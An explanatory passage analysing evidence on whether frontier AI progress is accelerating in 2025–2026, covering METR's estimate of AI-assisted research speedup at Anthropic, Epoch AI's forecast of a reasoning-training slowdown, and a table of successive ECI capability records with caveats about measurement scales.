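METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI help, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated speedup also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and methods, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including models from other companies lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been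 unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

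More output from researchers also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His colleagues disagreed about the assumptions, which include that code quality stayed the same. Even if the figure is correct, it describes individual researchers, who still have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips.

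AI help with research and reinforcement learning partly overlap as explanations. Developers trained coding agents partly with rewards from software tests, so if these agents speed up research, some of the later progress is an indirect result of reinforcement learning. This indirect effect could extend to skills that no verifier can check, for example if agents help researchers improve pre-training.

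### The slowdown that Epoch expected

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that the rapid scaling of reasoning training could last only about another year. If the computing used for this training kept growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3, it would soon match that of the largest training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as those runs did, roughly fourfold a year, so he expected progress in reasoning models to slow. Ord later reached a similar conclusion from the amount of computing that reinforcement learning requires.

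The ECI had shown no slowdown by November 2026. The record rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), a pace of 15 points a year, which is slightly above the long-run average for reasoning models. Later models raised the record further.

Josh You may still have been right about computing, because without public figures outsiders can't tell whether the growth of reinforcement learning slowed. If it slowed, something else kept the scores rising, such as better algorithms, better base models or help from AI, and the growth of reinforcement learning explains less of the recent pace than it seemed to. If it didn't slow, companies had more room to expand than You thought, and a slowdown may only have been postponed.

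### A jump, a steeper line or continuing acceleration

The three possible shapes lead to different expectations. After a one-off jump, progress returns to its old pace from a higher level. On a steeper line, every year brings the same larger gain. With continuing acceleration, each year brings more than the last. The successive ECI records show elements of all three:

| Period | Record at the end | Points a year |
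|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | 1 |
| April to December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | 22 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 13 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15 |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 27 |

The fast stretch in 2024 includes the jump to reasoning models. If the jump had been the only change, the record would have risen by about 6 points a year afterward, but it rose about twice that fast for the next 18 months. The data up to June 2026 therefore fit a jump followed by a steeper, roughly straight line.

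The last row would suggest continuing acceleration if it lasted, but it covers only five months and ends with a single model. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method before the last measurement, which moved strong models' scores by about a point on average. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 2 points below the line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 169, about 4 points above the line but within the expected range. Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above, at the upper edge of that range, though Bogaart and colleagues describe its score as "just one data point". Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), was almost exactly on the line.

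METR's work at Anthropic gives some independent support for a further speed-up, partly because it included models the company had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. When METR includes other companies' models, it estimates that progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, which still suggests acceleration but with much less confidence.

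All these shapes depend on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size, the way a thermometer does. The step from 130 to 140 on the ECI may be a larger or smaller improvement than the step from 160 to 170, and stretching part of the scale could turn a straight line into a curve. This is a serious problem for claims of gradual acceleration, especially for the last row of the table. It matters less for the effect of reasoning training, because stretching the scale can't change which of two models scored higher. R1 would still be ahead of the V3 model released a month earlier, and o1 would still be ahead of the larger GPT-4.5.
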